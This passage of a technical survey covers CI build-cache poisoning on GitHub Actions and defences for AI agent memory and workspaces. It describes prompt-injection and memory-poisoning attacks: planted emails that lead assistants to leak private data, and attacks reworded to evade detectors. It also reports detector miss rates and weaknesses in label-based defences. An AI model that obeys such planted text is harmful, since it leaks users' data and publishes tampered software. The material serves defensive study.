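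GitHub's example of a release job is questionable. A developer commenting on the proposal pointed out that a nightly build with write permission could poison a release job that restores from the same cache, and argued that publishing jobs should not restore from a cache at all. The objection is sound because the danger to a release job comes from what it reads. Of the three values, only `none` would help, since `read` would protect the job no better than `write`.

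The proposal didn't include a way for an organisation to impose a stricter default on all its repositories, though GitHub planned to work on one later. Administrators do have newer controls over which runs start. Smith (2026) described, in *GitHub Separates Who Writes Code From Who Runs Your CI*, settings that govern who and what can trigger a workflow, with a default block on `pull_request_target` due on 2 November. But Houwing (2026) warned in *Keep the creepy crawlies out of you workflows* that many of GitHub's new protections are optional for existing organisations, and that some can break existing workflows.

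### What projects can do themselves

A project's most complete protection is to remove the cache from its release jobs. This takes k out of the formula p = f(s, w, k), so it no longer matters who wrote to the cache or how. Cline and TanStack both did this after they were attacked, and GitHub recommends it in the guide to its code scanner, CodeQL.

Isolation makes releases slower because the release job has to download and build its packages afresh. This may add a few minutes per release for a small project, and far more for one that compiles large dependencies. Every project's releases also depend more on the package registry being available. Another developer who commented on GitHub's proposal had given up caching long before because the time saved wasn't worth the risk, but thought the choice was harder for bigger systems.

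A project that finds this impractical could try to keep separate caches for different levels of trust. This is difficult on GitHub, which shares caches by branch or tag, not by workflow. The CodeQL guide suggests giving each workflow its own names for cache entries. That prevents workflows from using each other's entries by accident, but as Khan found in 2024, the run that saves an entry chooses its name, so a hostile run with write access could save an entry under a name the release workflow uses. Moving releases to their own branch doesn't separate the caches either, because a run on any branch can also restore entries from the default branch.

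The CodeQL guide also recommends signing cache entries and checking the signature before use. This would give a real boundary if only trusted runs held the signing key. But GitHub's cache doesn't support signing, so as trackr.live notes, a project would have to build and maintain its own signing system.

The storage itself is cheap. GitHub gives each repository 10 GB free, and its example prices work out at $0.07 a month for each further gigabyte:

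(50 GB − 10 GB) × $0.07 = $2.80

A project that already fills its free allowance could therefore keep a second copy of everything for 10 × $0.07 = $0.70 a month. If the project doesn't raise its limit, GitHub deletes the least recently used entries, so storing one copy may cause entries from the other to be deleted. The main drawback of separate caches is the work needed to keep them separate.

### Limiting what a stolen credential can publish

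Separate publishing identities reduce what an attacker gains by poisoning the cache, though they don't protect the cache itself. Cline's nightly job held tokens that could also publish production versions. If the nightly builds had used their own publisher account and npm package, an attacker with stolen tokens could have reached only the people who had chosen to install test versions. But the maintainers would have had to manage and replace two sets of credentials, and users would have had to look for test versions under a different name.

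npm now offers another way to limit a credential. GitHub's *Stage-only npm tokens for safer automation* (2026) describes tokens that let a workflow submit a new version but not release it. A maintainer has to approve the release, using a second proof of identity as well as a password. Projects that use trusted publishing can also set up a workflow that may only submit versions. With such a limit, someone at Cline would have had to approve version 2.3.0 before anyone could install it, and TanStack's 84 malicious versions would have waited for a maintainer too.

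Approval takes a person's time at every release, so it suits production releases better than nightly builds. It also depends on the maintainer noticing that something is wrong, but a poisoned package can come from the usual workflow with valid provenance. The tokens can also still mark versions as deprecated and move npm's distribution tags, which determine the version users get by default. For trusted publishing, GitHub made moving these tags a separate permission that projects must turn on (*Opt-in dist-tag permissions for npm trusted publishing*, 2026).

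From January 2027, npm aims to block direct publishing with tokens that bypass two-factor authentication, so many projects will have to change their publishing set-up anyway.

### Fewer tools for agents that read public text

An agent that can't run commands is much less likely to place files in a cache, whatever instructions a stranger's text contains. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026), which explains the design of GitHub Agentic Workflows, argues that because agents can act on their own, nobody should trust them by default, especially when they have untrusted inputs. GitHub's *Security Best Practices* recommends listing the tools, commands and internet domains an agent may use and refusing everything else. It also recommends requiring an approval between planning a change and making it.

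GitHub Agentic Workflows, which became generally available in November, follow part of this advice by default. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) reports that the agent runs with read-only permissions and that separate jobs, each with its own limited permissions, make any changes. These protections don't cover custom jobs or workflows where the developer grants write permissions directly.

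Restricting the commands an agent can run makes it less useful. This matters little for an agent that only reads a bug report and suggests a label, as OpenAI's replacement for its Codex labeller does. But an agent has to run commands to reproduce a bug, and if it can't, maintainers have to do that work themselves. They also have to review any list of permitted commands whenever the project changes its tools.

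Another option is to keep strangers' text away from the agent. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes a filter in GitHub Agentic Workflows that removes untrusted content before the agent reads it. This suits an agent that helps maintainers with their own discussions, but a triage agent can't use it in the same way because it has to read strangers' bug reports.

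For most projects, removing the cache from the release job seems the best place to start. It is a small edit, it affects only releases, and it works even if every other run in the repository is hostile. Restricting the agent is still worthwhile, since a misled agent can do harm that doesn't involve a cache.

### What scanners find

Static checks search workflow files for dangerous patterns without running anything. One CodeQL query looks for workflows that save an outsider's files to the cache in the context of the default branch. GitHub rates the query's precision as high and the flaw's severity as 7.5. A companion query from GitHub covers cases where an outsider's text becomes part of a command. Ultralytics had a flaw of that kind. According to Houwing, one of its workflows inserted a pull request's branch name into a command.

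The first query's pattern closely resembles TanStack's workflow, but this doesn't show that CodeQL would have caught it. trackr.live points out that someone would have to run the current queries on the old workflow to find out, and that TanStack's postmortem says only that a scanner might have noticed it.

Agents are harder for such checks. sisaku-security's *Cache Poisoning Rule*, from another scanner, raises an alert only when a workflow has all three of these features:

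- It starts from a comment, `pull_request_target` or `workflow_run`.
- It fetches a pull request's code.
- It uses a caching component.

This rule would have missed Cline's triage workflow, which ran on new issues and fetched only the project's own code. The third condition is also too narrow, because before June a run could write to the cache even if its workflow never used caching.

Because of the June rule, a workflow that the first CodeQL query flags on GitHub's own service may no longer be able to save to the default branch's cache. The alert is still useful, because the workflow handles an outsider's files where it may have access to secrets.

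### Whether cache writes appear in the logs

GitHub's documentation supports the gap in the audit log that trackr.live reported after the June change. Two older GitHub event lists, *audit log events for your enterprise* and one in English, contain only one event for the Actions cache, which is the deletion of an entry through GitHub's API.

When a run tries to save to the cache and is refused, its log now shows a warning. GitHub's caching component writes this warning, so it is more useful for finding legitimate workflows that need updating than for detecting attacks.

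Maintainers can make up for some of this by regularly recording the list of cache entries and looking for new ones that appear at odd times. On a busy project, several runs may overlap, so the times alone won't show which run wrote an entry. For this reason, trackr.live also recommends monitoring the build machines for unusual network traffic or file changes. Several developers who commented on GitHub's proposal asked for cache entries to include their provenance. One suggested that a package's signed provenance should also record whether its build had read from a cache, so that users could see that a cache was involved even if they couldn't see what it contained.

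### Gaps in the rule

GitHub's rule treats a run as trusted if a trusted person or a timer started it, whatever the run reads. A maintainer can start an agent by hand to summarise the week's bug reports, and a scheduled agent can do the same every night. Both runs keep write access to main's cache while reading text from strangers. trackr.live notes that a permitted event doesn't make every input to the workflow trustworthy. Under Biba's low-water mark, the agent would lose its right to write as soon as it read the first report. GitHub's token stays the same for the whole run, so maintainers should set `cache-mode` to `read` or `none` for such an agent themselves.

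An attacker can also get into a trusted run through a compromised dependency. Khan warned in 2024 that if an attacker takes over a package that a workflow on the main branch uses, the package's code can obtain that run's cache credential and reach other workflows, even if the first workflow has few other permissions. The June rule doesn't address this, because the run may have started from an ordinary push.

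Workflow lockfiles deal with part of the problem. GitHub introduced them as a preview on 14 October (GitHub, 2026) and made them generally available two weeks later, with a policy that lets administrators require them (GitHub, 2026). A lockfile records the exact version of each ready-made component that a workflow uses, so an attacker who later changes what a version name points to can't add new code to the run. GitHub cautions that locking a component doesn't show that it is safe. The lockfiles also don't cover the project's own package dependencies or the contents of the cache.

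The rule also may not apply outside GitHub's own hosted service. The June announcement didn't mention GitHub Enterprise Server, the copy of GitHub that companies can run themselves. Its documentation for version 3.21 describes the same read-only rule, but organisations on older versions need to check what theirs does. Other CI providers set their own rules about which runs may write to a cache, so projects that use them can't assume they have equivalent protection.

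The case for the June change is that the TanStack and Cline attacks both needed a cache write that GitHub no longer allows. No published trial measures how many attacks the change prevents, and one would be difficult to run because nobody knows how often people tried to poison caches before it. GitHub could count the saves it now refuses, but many presumably come from harmless workflows whose maintainers haven't updated them.

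## Isolating agent memory and workspaces

Removing an assistant's memory, unlike removing a build cache, makes the assistant less capable, so designers try to keep the memory and limit what an outsider can do through it. Some designs try to detect harmful text, others restrict what an agent may save or recall, and the strictest use software outside the model to block actions that depend on untrusted information.

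### Spotting poisoned text

Dash and colleagues tested four prompt-injection detectors on attacks from MPBench and measured each detector's false alarm rate on harmless text. They divided the attacks into those with a telltale sign, such as a command to remember something, and those that look like an ordinary fact or a record of past work.

| Detector | All attacks caught | False alarms | Caught, with a telltale sign | Caught, looking ordinary |
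|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 67.67% | 1% | 84% | 42.5% |
| CommandSans | 52% | 45% | 68% | 28% |
| PIGuard | 38% | 0.3% | 52% | 18% |
| DataFilter | 23% | 53% | 29% | 11% |

PromptArmor, which uses a large language model to read each text, did best but missed more than half of the attacks that looked ordinary. Retraining on memory poisoning raised the rates of PIGuard and CommandSans by about nine points each, while adapting PromptArmor lowered its rate to 62%. Dash and colleagues conclude that the weakness is structural, because a false network policy can be worded just like a true one.

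Even a 1% false-alarm rate is a burden when attacks are rare. If one document in a thousand is poisoned, then in a batch of 100,000, PromptArmor would catch about 68 of the 100 poisoned documents and raise 999 false alarms, so only one alarm in sixteen would be genuine.

*When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) found a wider gap using its own attacks. PromptArmor, running on a small GPT model, flagged 85% of the attacks written as commands but only 6% of those written as facts or polite requests. DataFilter flagged no attacks of either kind. In *Utility Under Attack* (2026), a screen that checked memories before saving them rejected none of 360 false statements.

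A filter that runs only when the agent saves an entry has one chance to catch a bad one. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), a survey of coding-agent security, reports that current defences usually check entries when they are written and don't reassess them later. It adds that deleting a bad entry may not remove its influence, which is consistent with how the attacker's text spread to new entries in MemoryDojo.

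Pulipaka and colleagues instead used a language model's activations, the numbers each of its layers produces as it reads. They trained small classifiers, called probes, on the activations of six models to distinguish poisoned documents, which contain a planted memory, from harmless ones. The best single-layer probes had an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.99. AUROC is the probability that a probe scores a random poisoned document higher than a random harmless one, so guessing would achieve 0.5. As few as 125 training documents were enough to exceed 0.95.

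These results are strong, but they can't be compared directly with PromptArmor's because AUROC isn't a catch rate at a fixed level of false alarms. The probes were also trained on documents that try to make the model save something, so they may do worse on a false fact that contains no such attempt. To use the probes, a developer needs access to the model's activations, which companies that rent out models generally don't provide. Moving a signal from one model to another was difficult. A simple method of matching the two models' activations gave results close to chance (0.48–0.54), while a better one reached 0.74–0.85.

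### Rules for saving and recalling

Torres and colleagues tested their attack on five memory systems, each with four models, before adding any defence. The attacker's text arrived in an email or calendar invitation. The agents stored it in about 98% of cases and acted on it in about 60%.

The AM-Sentry defence combines a policy for saving memories with a screen for recalled ones. Under the strictest policy, a language model scores each proposed memory on seven points, including whether it could change the agent's behaviour and how far to trust its source. Ordinary code rejects any memory that fails the behaviour check and combines the other scores. A second model then checks for signs that the text manipulated the first. When the agent recalls a saved memory, the screen can still drop it, for instance because it contains instructions and came from an untrusted source.

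Attacks written as facts or polite requests were the hardest to detect. The strictest policy let an average of 15% of them into memory with GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 77% with Llama 3.1 8B, which struggled with the checklist. Adding the recall screen brought the share of these attacks that changed the agent's behaviour below 12% with the first three models and to 20% with Llama.

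The defence made the agents only slightly less useful. Torres and colleagues tested each agent's recall and tool use after a simulated work week in which some deadlines and meetings changed. With A-Mem, the memory system they discuss most fully, the score for how closely answers matched the correct ones fell by 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1 in most of the stricter settings. But the attackers didn't know about the defence, and the researchers chose the weights in its formulas by intuition.

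A milder version of the policy shows how much those choices matter. It calculates a vulnerability score

V = t × (1 − o)

and rejects a memory if V is 0.6 or more. Here t is high for instructions and low for plain information, and o is high for sources the user knows. An instruction (t = 1) from an untrusted email (o = 0.2) scores 0.8, so the policy rejects it. Contact details (t = 0.1) from the same email score only 0.08. The formula therefore has almost no power against a false address, although a false address is the paper's own leading example of an attack. With Gemini, this version let in at least 70% of attacks.

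Developers can also tell the model to ignore any instruction in an outside document to save something. Pulipaka and colleagues used an automatic method to improve the wording of this defence, and the improved version stopped every attempt to plant a personal memory in Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. With Kimi K2.6, it cut the attack's success rate from 95% to 6%, but the rate rose to 65% once the researchers adapted the attack to the defence.

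In *Trojan Hippo Bench*, Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) tested the attack on an email assistant that reads one malicious message, works normally for 100 sessions and then receives private information from its user. The attack succeeds if the assistant sends that information to the attacker. They used an automatic search to refine the message separately for each defence they tested. The table gives results for Gemini 3.1 Pro with a memory system that searches past conversations.

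| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Mean task success | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 99% | 99% |
| Save only what the user typed | 5% | 89% | 70% |
| Save nothing after reading the inbox | 5% | 71% | 0% |
| Limit each entry to 80 characters | 30% | 89% | 88% |
| Block sending in any session that untrusted text has reached | 0% | 71% | 0% |

Each attack rate comes from 60 runs, so 5% means three successful attacks. The usefulness test covered seven types of task, and the harmonic mean falls to zero if the assistant fails completely at any one of them.

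Saving only what the user typed mainly hurt the assistant's recall of its own earlier suggestions, with success falling from 95% to 25%. When the assistant saved nothing after reading the inbox, it forgot everything it learned there, including what the user wanted it to know. Shortening entries improved security the least, because the search for attacks turned up ones short enough to fit the limit. In a different type of memory, a plain list that the assistant always sees, the length limit made no difference and 85% of attacks still succeeded.

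### Labels on each memory

A less drastic option is to keep an outsider's information and record where it came from. *Ask, Forget, Repair* (Motwani, 2026) tested whether showing the model this provenance is enough or whether software must also enforce it. Six models worked as office assistants through 60 simulated sessions, paying invoices and sending reports to invented companies. Some documents contained false details or unwanted instructions, 150 in all for each model.

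Motwani compared an ordinary memory with two labelled ones. In the first labelled memory, the model could see whether each entry came from the user or an outside document, but could use entries from either. In the second, software prevented untrusted entries from starting an action and asked the user to confirm any untrusted detail an action needed. The simulated user wrongly approved one in ten planted details. The last three columns come from separate runs without attacks.

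| Model | Attacks that succeeded: no labels | Labels shown | Labels enforced | Requests completed without the user: no labels | Labels shown | Labels enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% | 100% | 93% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 75% | 86% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% | 95% | 82% | 86% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% | 98% | 90% | 86% |
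| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 70% | 86% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% | 89% | 75% | 86% |

Showing the labels was almost enough for four of the models. In all 990 cases where a model had both a trusted and an untrusted entry and used one of them, it chose the trusted one. When asked to act with only untrusted information available, Claude Sonnet, Claude Haiku and Gemini never used it, but Llama used it in 347 of 349 cases. Enforcing labels is worthwhile even with a careful model, because a developer can't be sure how the next version will treat them.

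Enforcement also made the careful models more useful than labels alone did. The memory system regularly merged entries on the same topic, and a merged entry took the lowest trust level of its parts. If a user confirmed a supplier's bank account, that answer could merge with the supplier's original email and become untrusted, and the model would later ask the same question again. About half of Gemini's questions under the labels-only design concerned details the user had already given. The enforced design kept trusted and untrusted entries apart, so the user's answers stayed trusted.

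Labels made it easier to clean up after an attack. When Motwani withdrew every document that had carried a planted item, the labelled memories lost all the planted entries. Without labels, 67% to 93% of the stored items remained, because the agents' notes didn't record their source. Since the labels covered whole sessions, the clean-up would also have removed some true facts, but Motwani did not measure how many.

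The attacks used fixed wording and did not adapt to the labels. The wording doesn't affect enforcement, but a careless user can weaken it. When the simulated user approved half of the false details, 15% of attacks on Llama succeeded. Attacks on the two Claude models and Gemini still never succeeded, because those models never proposed an untrusted detail for an action, so the user had nothing false to approve.

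*PerMIT* uses approval more strictly. A separate model with no tools searches the untrusted memory, and the main model receives only a placeholder for what that model finds. The main model can read the content only after a person or a checking model approves the exact text. In tests on the benchmark Das and colleagues used, no attacks succeeded when a language model did the checking, and at most 10% succeeded when the system approved everything.

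Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a mean task success rate of 93% when it checked its own memories and 86% with an undefended search memory. GPT-5.4's rate was 83% when it checked its memories and 99% with the undefended memory. Part of the difference comes from how *PerMIT* searches memory, so neither comparison isolates the effect of checking.

An approval in *PerMIT* applies to one exact value and one tool, but isn't limited to one purpose. If a user approves an address for sending a newsletter, the agent may later use it to send a contract without asking again.

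### Blocking actions outside the model

In 2025 two designs, CaMeL and FIDES, extended this kind of enforcement to everything an agent reads, not only its memory. Both build on Willison's Dual LLM pattern, in which one model plans the work and calls tools while another, without tools, reads untrusted text. The planner handles that text only by reference, without reading it.

CaMeL, by Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, adds rules on what the agent may do with each piece of data and can ask the user for confirmation. Motwani writes that safety then does not depend on the model's cooperation. According to *PerMIT*, the CaMeL paper left formal verification of the design to future work.

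FIDES is the design by Costa and colleagues at Microsoft. It gives each piece of data two labels, one for integrity and one for who may read it. *SPA* (2026), a later design for agents that keep working across several requests, explains that the planner's context takes a label combined from everything the planner has seen. Before each tool call, software outside the model checks two rules:

- An action with serious consequences may go ahead only if trusted information led to it.
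- A message may go out only if every recipient has the right to read what it contains.

FIDES hides a tool's result from the planner only when showing it would lower the trust level of the context. If a user asks the agent to summarise three emails and send the summary to a colleague, the emails never enter the planner's context. The planner calls a second model to summarise them, receives a reference to the summary and passes that reference to the messaging tool. A malicious email can still make the summary wrong, but it can't change the recipient, because the planner set the recipient before any untrusted text could reach it.

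When the planner needs information from untrusted text, such as whether an email asks for a meeting, the second model's fixed answer format can be limited to yes or no. A rule may treat such an answer as safe enough to act on.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of 97 office, travel, banking and Slack tasks with 36 attacker goals. The next table shows the share of tasks each planner completed with GPT-4o when there was no attack. The average gives the four areas equal weight.

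| Planner | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no checks | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% | 84% | 152 |
| Ordinary, with checks | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% | 42% | 0 |
| FIDES, with checks | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% | 50% | 0 |

The checks stopped every attack but halved the number of tasks an ordinary planner could complete. Hiding text recovered eight points of that loss on average. Without the checks, FIDES allowed 21 attacks because the planner could open the hidden text.

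A better model reduces the loss in task completion. FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks with OpenAI's o1, compared with 41% with a less capable model, and current models are far more capable than either. But no model can eliminate the loss, because many of the banking tasks require the agent to follow instructions in a file, and the rules are meant to prevent that when the file is untrusted.

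The guarantee doesn't cover what the agent's choice of actions can reveal, the gap that *The LLMbda Calculus* criticised. Costa and colleagues argue that closing that gap would make the agent too restricted to be useful.

The later benchmark AgentDyn uses tasks that change as the agent works, and *PerMIT* cites its finding that CaMeL completed none of them. The tests were automated, so there may have been nobody to give the confirmations CaMeL can request. Still, CaMeL keeps its planner from seeing what the agent finds, so it is bound to struggle when the next step depends on that information.

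### Labels that outlast a session

A guarantee about one session gives little assurance about stored state if the labels disappear when the session ends. In the mathematical model behind FIDES, anything a tool writes to storage keeps a label that combines those of the call and the data the tool read. The AgentDojo tests, however, covered only single tasks and attached labels as tools read the data. A developer who adds memory to such a system has to store each entry's label with it or treat the whole memory as untrusted. *MemLineage* criticises FIDES for erasing its labels but calls it the strongest published design of its kind.

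The last defence in Das and colleagues' table is built for several sessions. It is in effect Biba's low-water mark with two levels, trusted and untrusted, and has four rules:

1. A session becomes untrusted when the agent reads the inbox or recalls an untrusted memory.
2. It stays untrusted until it ends.
3. Every memory takes the level of the session that wrote it, permanently.
4. An untrusted session cannot send anything.

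Das and colleagues prove that the attack can't succeed under these rules. To recall the planted text, the assistant must have saved it after reading the inbox, so the memory is untrusted. Recalling it makes the later session untrusted too, and an untrusted session can't send messages.

The proof assumes that no untrusted text ever enters memory with a trusted label. Das and colleagues recorded no successful attack in any configuration, but *PerMIT* reports a 10% attack success rate against the same defence with the model GLM-5 in two memory systems. A correct implementation should make that impossible, so either some labels were missing or the two groups counted successes differently. The theorem is sound in either case, but it applies only to software that follows its rules.

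Someone could also change a label after the agent has saved it. *MemLineage* protects against this by signing each entry together with its label, so changing either without the right key invalidates the signature. The signature would still be valid if the agent had given the entry the wrong label to begin with.

*Flowsh* (2026) applies the same idea to workspaces. It is a command shell, the program through which an agent runs commands, and it stores a trust label for each file in the file system's metadata. If an agent reads a stranger's text and then changes a file, the file takes on the text's lower trust level. The label remains when another command or a later session opens the file, even under a different name.

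This could help with attacks like Rehberger's, in which one coding agent changed another's settings, if the second agent also ran inside *Flowsh* and its rules barred settings from untrusted files. *Flowsh* trusts programs outside the shell, including the developer's own tools, and they can change the labels. It therefore wouldn't protect an agent from software already running freely on the developer's computer.

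### Memory and workspaces in current products

GitHub's Copilot Memory limits whose actions can create a fact, and Copilot checks each fact against the current code before using it. The check should work well for a claim that the code can contradict, such as which file holds the database settings. It is less useful for a claim about how the team likes to work, because the code may fit the claim whether or not it is true. The limit on who can create facts has the same weakness as GitHub's list of trusted events for the cache, because it doesn't account for what the agent reads after it starts. Under the rules of Das and colleagues, a maintainer's session that had read a stranger's bug report could save only untrusted facts.

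Some cloud coding agents, including Claude Code's cloud version, start each session on a fresh machine, which limits what one session can leave behind for the next. With this setup, the package in Cisco's attack would have had to change the agent's memory files again in each session, though it could do so if every session installed it.

The repository persists between runs, so reviewing proposed changes remains the barrier against a harmful instruction file. OpenAI also reuses prepared Codex containers, but it saves them before any agent has worked in them. If it saved them after an agent's work, they would be shared state, much like a build cache.

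All of this comes from the companies' product documentation, which describes the designs' intended behavior but contains no measurements of how well they resist attacks.

### What separation costs

One objection to strict separation is that much of what makes memory useful comes from outside, such as a supplier's genuine email about new bank details or a colleague's message moving a meeting. *PerMIT* argues that barring all influence from untrusted memory would also bar legitimate tasks that depend on it.

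Motwani cites two studies in which the loss was large. Cerruti and colleagues found that filtering memories by source cut legitimate actions from 93% to 53%. Zhan and colleagues gave each merged memory the most restrictive label among its sources, and task success fell to about 5%.

Showing the agent trusted memories first is a gentler alternative, but the ranking is hard to tune. In *Utility Under Attack*, the original setting made no detectable difference to attacks. A corrected setting subtracted 0.245 points from the score of every untrusted memory, when a memory could get at most 0.45 points for matching the request. An untrusted memory then could not outrank a trusted one that was even moderately relevant.

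Other researchers have found that defences barely reduce performance, but this may be because a defence does nothing. Bhowmik (2026), in *The Price of Safety*, ran four defences without any attack and found no detectable loss of accuracy. Two never acted, and a third blocked 9 of 2,250 turns. The fourth withheld at least one memory from 15% of questions. Bhowmik audited 50 of the withheld memories and found that the content justified withholding only two.

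Asking the user is a better reply to the objection, because it lets outside information become trusted. In Motwani's test, each useful fact from outside required one exchange with the user, after which the assistant could use it freely. The 15 such facts accounted for 14% of the 105 requests in each run. The number of exchanges grows with the number of new facts, not requests, so an assistant that pays the same suppliers every month would soon stop asking, while one that meets new people every day would keep interrupting its user. Motwani's simulated user always knew the right answer, but a real user might look it up in the same false email.

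*PerMIT* proposes sharing approvals, so that once enough users have approved an entry, others can use it without checking it. In a simulated community of 120 people, this cut each user's approvals by 38%. The saving depends on reviewers making mostly independent mistakes, and adding members doesn't help much if they would all approve the same false entry. Sharing suits general knowledge, such as how to fix a phone connection, better than one person's bank details.

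More precise labels would reduce the number of questions. *MemLineage* traces which earlier entries contributed to a new one, instead of giving the whole session one label. Motwani reports that this allowed harmless actions that session-wide labels had blocked. But it requires estimating what influenced the model, and an attacker benefits if the estimate misses something.

Das and colleagues conclude that the right defence depends on what the assistant is used for. Saving nothing after reading the inbox gave the best balance of security and usefulness for users who mostly want the assistant to remember things, while saving only what the user typed was better for those who mostly want help with email. An agent that never needs to send anything loses little if software blocks it from sending.

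An agent that publishes software is one of the easier agents to protect, because it needs very little of what other agents have learned. Its owners could let it read only notes that a maintainer has approved, and keep what a support agent remembers about customers in a separate store. An email assistant is much harder to protect, because it has to read strangers' messages and act on its owner's behalf, often in the same session.
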